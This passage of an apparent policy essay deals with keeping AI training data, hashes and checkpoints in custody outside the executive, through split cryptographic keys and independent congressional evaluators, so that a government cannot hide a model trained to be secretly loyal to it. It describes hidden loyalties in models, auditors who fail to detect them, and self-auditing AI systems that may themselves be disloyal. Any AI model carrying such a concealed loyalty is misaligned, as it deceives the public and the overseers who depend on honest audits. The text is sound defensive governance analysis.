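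A recent American dispute shows how one legal opinion can affect many offices. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 gives the United States ownership of a president's official papers and requires their preservation. On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the act is unconstitutional and that the president need not comply with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* explains that the executive branch customarily treats such opinions as binding. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which sued over the change, also cites a February 2025 presidential order that requires compliance with the Attorney General's legal opinions.

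The justice minister in the example could likewise declare the rule on keeping copies unconstitutional. All four offices could then delete the data the same afternoon and each claim to be following the law.

#### Executive, legislature and courts

Suppose instead that parliament's audit office holds a copy of the fine-tuning data and the supreme court's registry holds the hash. The program head's order now destroys only the ministry's copy. The reviewer collects the file from the audit office, hashes it and compares the result with the court's hash. If they match, she has all 50,000 examples and proof that the audit office hasn't altered them.

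Defeating this arrangement would require influence over parliament and the court as well as the executive. A governing party with a large majority might have that influence. It could pass a law ordering the audit office to destroy its copy, but it would have to do so in public.

The court needs to hold its part before a dispute begins. In the American case, *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Judge John Bates ruled on May 20 that the White House must keep following the records law. The ruling came seven weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, which is fast for a court, but an injunction can't restore a file that an administrator has already deleted.

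The public might also trust the record too much because three respected institutions hold matching copies. Those institutions can preserve only what the ministry gave them, which may have been just the 49,750 clean examples. Each custodian should therefore certify only that it received a file with a certain hash on a certain date, and leave any statement about the model to the reviewer. Custodians also have to restore and hash their copies regularly, because a disk that nobody has read for three years may no longer work.

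#### Keys that need several holders to agree

An encrypted copy is useless without its key, so the state can also divide control by splitting the key. Adi Shamir published a standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it:

1. The office draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and has a random slope, say 3.
2. It gives each person one point on the line. At positions 1, 2 and 3, the heights are 10, 13 and 16.
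3. Any two people can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7.

One point is not enough to find the key, because a line can be drawn through that point and any possible key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. To require three people instead of two, the office uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

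The number required affects who can read the data and who can make it unreadable:

| Shares needed | Holders who could read the data in secret | Holders who could block access by destroying their shares |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Any 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| All 5 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the state gives one share each to the ministry, the supreme court, the audit office, the largest governing party and the largest opposition party, and requires three shares to open the data. After the program head's order, the ministry's share is gone, but any three of the other four holders can still open the data. If the state required all five shares, the ministry could make the evidence unreadable by destroying its own.

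Splitting the key doesn't protect the encrypted file itself, so at least two institutions must store copies. The holders must also open the file once on receipt and check its hash, or the ministry could deposit random noise. If a court later orders personal data erased, three holders can destroy their shares, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable.

| Arrangement | What it stops | Who could defeat it | What survives the deletion order |
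|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | Outsiders and junior staff | Its head and one administrator | Perhaps a witness's testimony |
| Several agencies under one executive | A minister acting alone | The head of government | The other agencies' copies, unless the head of government intervenes |
| Executive, legislature and courts | The executive acting alone | A party that controls all three | Parliament's copy and the court's hash |
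| The same, with a key that needs 3 of 5 shares | The executive acting alone, and a thief with one copy | Any three holders together | Parliament's copy, which three of the remaining four can open |

### Evaluators who work for the executive

The people who test government models have a similar conflict of interest. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman made this argument for the Foundation for American Innovation. The US executive branch has a strong incentive to catch a model that favors its developer or a foreign power, and bodies such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test for that. But these bodies have no such incentive to look for loyalty to the executive itself. Every institution now in a position to evaluate the most advanced models belongs to the executive, and its evaluations are classified.

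AI companies are poorly placed to resist government pressure. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, worth up to $200 million each. The executive branch also grants export licenses for chips and enforces antitrust law. Dillingham and colleagues think a company might bias its model without being asked, because companies learn to anticipate what their regulators want. They add that evaluators with enough access to check a model for hidden loyalties can also use that access to influence the model.

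The argument rests on incentives. The main precedent is the pressure that Biden administration officials put on social media companies to remove posts. Lower courts found that the pressure was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them on standing, the question of who may sue, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. Even so, a second evaluator who works for someone else is justified without proof that the first has overlooked a problem, just as companies hire outside accountants without proof that their own have done so.

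Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up an evaluator with legal authority to test the models that government offices use. It could be part of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, or of a revived Office of Technology Assessment, a former congressional agency. The proposal focuses on testing models, but without the training data the evaluator could miss a model's hidden aim, as did the auditing team that could only question the model. Keeping a copy of the record in the same office would give the evaluator the training data as well as the authority to test.

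They also claim that regular evaluation would let a company answer an official's improper request by truthfully saying that nobody could insert a loyalty undetected. The auditing experiments don't support that, since auditors have missed loyalties even when they knew the principal. The company could truthfully say only that an independent team would look for one, though that might be enough to make an official hesitate.

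A congressional evaluator may have its own conflict of interest when the president's party controls Congress. Forethought recommends that several representatives from every major party receive information about AI projects. Giving the opposition a share of the cryptographic key follows the same principle.

### Theft, cost and delay

Security officials have a serious objection to this, because every extra copy is another target for foreign spies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that nobody can take back stolen model weights. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep even their data filters secret, since an attacker who understands a filter can write poisoned text that gets past it.

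Suppose a spy has a 1 percent chance each year of stealing the data from any one site. Over ten years, the chance of a theft is about 10 percent with one site and 26 percent with three. If every copy is encrypted and the key is split into five shares, three of which are needed to decrypt the data, the chance falls to about 0.8 percent. This assumes that the spy has the same 1 percent yearly chance of stealing each share and that the thefts are independent, which may be too optimistic for a foreign service that targets all five holders at once. Splitting the key also doesn't protect the ministry's own unencrypted working copy, whose security doesn't depend on how many other copies exist.

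The objection is also much stronger for some parts of the record than for others. Hashes can go to anyone. Leaked fine-tuning examples would reveal some secrets but not the model, so several institutions can reasonably hold encrypted copies. A late checkpoint is almost as valuable to a thief as the finished weights, so the state might keep only one extra set of checkpoints, encrypted, in a building that the courts guard, and accept a greater risk of losing them.

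The cost is modest compared with that of the main training run. The example's 1,000 checkpoints fill 500 hard disks, so a second set would add $300,000 if each disk costs $600. The main run used 48 million chip-hours, or $96 million at an assumed $2 per hour. Guards and cleared staff would probably cost more than the disks.

Outside custody doesn't have to delay training either. Each segment takes about 2.4 hours, and the program can deposit the hash of the next segment's data while the current one is running. If people had to approve each of the 1,000 deposits, at ten minutes apiece, the approvals would add about a week to a 100-day run. The custodians can avoid this by issuing receipts automatically, and still require human approval for deletions.

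### Plans for a centralized AGI project

Forethought warns against a government bringing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people in all intellectual work. A lone project could get so far ahead that no outsider could check its models for secret loyalties. Any AI systems the project used to audit itself might be disloyal too.

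Forethought recommends giving auditors a wider range of records than most proposals do. Besides the model, its training data and the training code, Forethought says auditors should ideally get the code that generated the data, the full history of code changes, and logs. These logs could include activity on researchers' own machines and the written reasoning of AI systems that helped build the model. For a centralized project, Forethought also recommends oversight by legislative committees and courts, and ideally by allied countries.

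It also recommends hashing the weights immediately after training and saving the hash "in multiple safe places". The recommendation does not specify who should control these places, so in a state program they could all belong to the same ministry. It also sets no period for keeping the logs.

Forethought acknowledges that security measures of this kind can slow down work, and that a court might demand the logs as evidence. A reviewer would consider that possible demand a good reason to have logs, but it also gives an official with something to hide a reason to keep as few as possible. The project therefore can't be left to decide how much to log.

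Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American project under direct government control and proposes seven safety features. They include a board of technical experts that could block the training or use of a model, a special inspector general, and protected channels for staff who disagree with their superiors. Congress would give the board its authority, and its members would have the same access to data centers, information and people as on-site contractors.

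None of the key recommendations requires the project to preserve its training data, logs or checkpoints. An inspector general can demand documents but can obtain only those that someone has kept. The plan includes a team to develop verification technology, but its purpose is to check whether countries comply with AI treaties, not how the project trained its own models. Hastings-Woodhouse lists an internal coup among the crises to prepare for but treats the wider danger of concentrated power as outside the work's scope.

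The plan would be easy to extend. Its board votes before training starts, after pretraining and before anyone uses the model inside the project. The law could forbid each vote until outside custodians confirmed they had received the hashes and copies for the previous stage.

### What US records law covers

American agencies already have a general duty to keep records under the Federal Records Act. NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), which the National Archives and Records Administration sent to agencies on August 21, explains how the act applies to AI. Information in any format is a federal record if an agency makes or receives it in the course of public business and keeps it, or ought to keep it, as evidence of its activities or because the information is valuable. The guidance sorts AI materials as follows:

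| Material | Likely a federal record? |
|---|---|
| Models, algorithms and code written by or for an agency | Yes |
| Commercial AI software that the agency hasn't significantly modified | No |
| Copies of agency records used to train AI | Yes |
| Data that the agency must return to a vendor after training | No |
| A log of staff activity that the agency merely retains | No, unless it uses the log, for example in an investigation |

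The weights of a model that an agency trains for itself would therefore probably count as records. The status of training logs is less clear, because the guidance focuses on everyday use of AI products and discusses logs of users' queries, not logs of training runs. Training logs could qualify as records of a system's development, which NARA lists as a separate category.

An agency may destroy a record only under a schedule that NARA has approved. The general schedule for system development records has allowed destruction five years after an agency replaces or shuts down the system. No general schedule covers datasets that an agency keeps solely for training AI, so it may not destroy those that count as records until NARA approves a specific schedule for them. An American official who ordered the deletion in the example would need an approved schedule, regardless of the program's routine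 rule.

But the official would have two ways around this. A contractor could supply the examples under an agreement that requires their return, so that they probably never become federal records. The official could also call a file an "intermediary" record, meaning one used to create a later record, which an agency may destroy as soon as the later one exists. This argument is weak for training datasets, which NARA says the general schedules don't cover, but stronger for checkpoints, since each one is used to produce the next. The agency itself is mainly responsible for deciding what counts as a record.

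A classified model can also be a federal record, because the definition applies regardless of classification. But classification limits who can check that the agency has kept the model. The public can't obtain classified files through a freedom-of-information request, and every inspector or outside custodian needs a clearance and a secure room. The guidance doesn't cover how to handle classified programs, and it doesn't require agencies to hash their records or deposit copies with another branch of government.

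The penalties are severe on paper. Under section 2071 of the federal criminal code, anyone who willfully and unlawfully destroys an official record faces up to three years in prison. A custodian who does so also loses office and is barred from holding federal office again. A NARA memo (2026) requires each agency to name a senior official directly responsible for records, so investigators would at least know which official to question first.

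But the Justice Department would have to prosecute, and the president can pardon federal crimes. Officials who expect the government to stay in power therefore have little to fear from this law. They have more to fear once it has lost an election, unless the president pardons them during its last eight weeks in office.

Courts could eventually demand more information about an agency's AI systems. When someone challenges an agency's decision, a judge reviews the administrative record, the file of material behind the decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes requiring that file to describe any AI system involved and the data used to train it. A judge outside the agency would then see a description of the training data, though not the data itself.

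### A government that stops keeping the record

A government that wants a secretly loyal model might keep no record. Neither cryptography nor outside custody can preserve a file that nobody deposits. A law that requires deposits can still make a missing one visible, if it took effect before the training began.

The fight over presidential papers shows the difference a legal duty to keep records makes. For about 200 years, American presidents decided for themselves what to do with their papers, according to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). A missing document didn't show then that a president had broken a rule. After Watergate, Congress required presidents to preserve their records, and every later president complied until 2026. When the Trump administration announced that it would stop complying, outsiders could compare its new policy with a known duty. Watchdog groups,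 including CREW, sued and won a preliminary injunction that covers even Signal messages, according to CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026).

The administration argues that keeping so many records burdens the White House and could discourage advisers from speaking honestly. In an AI program, that concern carries some weight for rater instructions and approval notes, which may contain frank discussion, but very little for hashes and checkpoints. When an appeals court heard the case on October 16, the judges pressed the government's lawyer to explain where a president's authority over his own papers would end, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The administration still tried to escape the records law, but because of that law it had to do so openly, and a court had something to enforce.

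Parliament could require a weekly deposit for the national model and forbid ministries to use any model whose final hash is missing from the court's registry. The custodians would notice a missed deposit on the next working day, while staff still remembered what they had done. If parliament passed the law only after a scandal, officials could truthfully say nobody had told them to keep the data.

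Earlier versions of public reports are useful for the same reason. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) compares three years of agencies' lists of their AI systems to see how descriptions of the same system changed with the reporting rules. Outsiders can make that comparison only if someone has kept the old lists. The inventories describe what a system is for, so they cannot replace a training record, but an agency that used a model without listing it would also have to explain that omission.

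A prior duty also means that a cover-up needs more people. Suppose each person asked to help has a 90 percent chance of agreeing and staying silent. A plan that needs two people in one agency succeeds 81 percent of the time, while one that needs twelve across three branches succeeds only 28 percent. Real people don't decide independently, and fear can silence all twelve at once. Forethought still thinks safeguards may deter some leaders who would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity.

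Some gaps in the record will be innocent, since disks fail and networks go down. But if the law excuses every gap blamed on a fault, officials can hide a week's work by reporting a fault. The law should give the program a few days to report a failure and let the custodians send an engineer to inspect the equipment. Ministries should have to keep using the last recorded version of the model until the missing deposit arrives.
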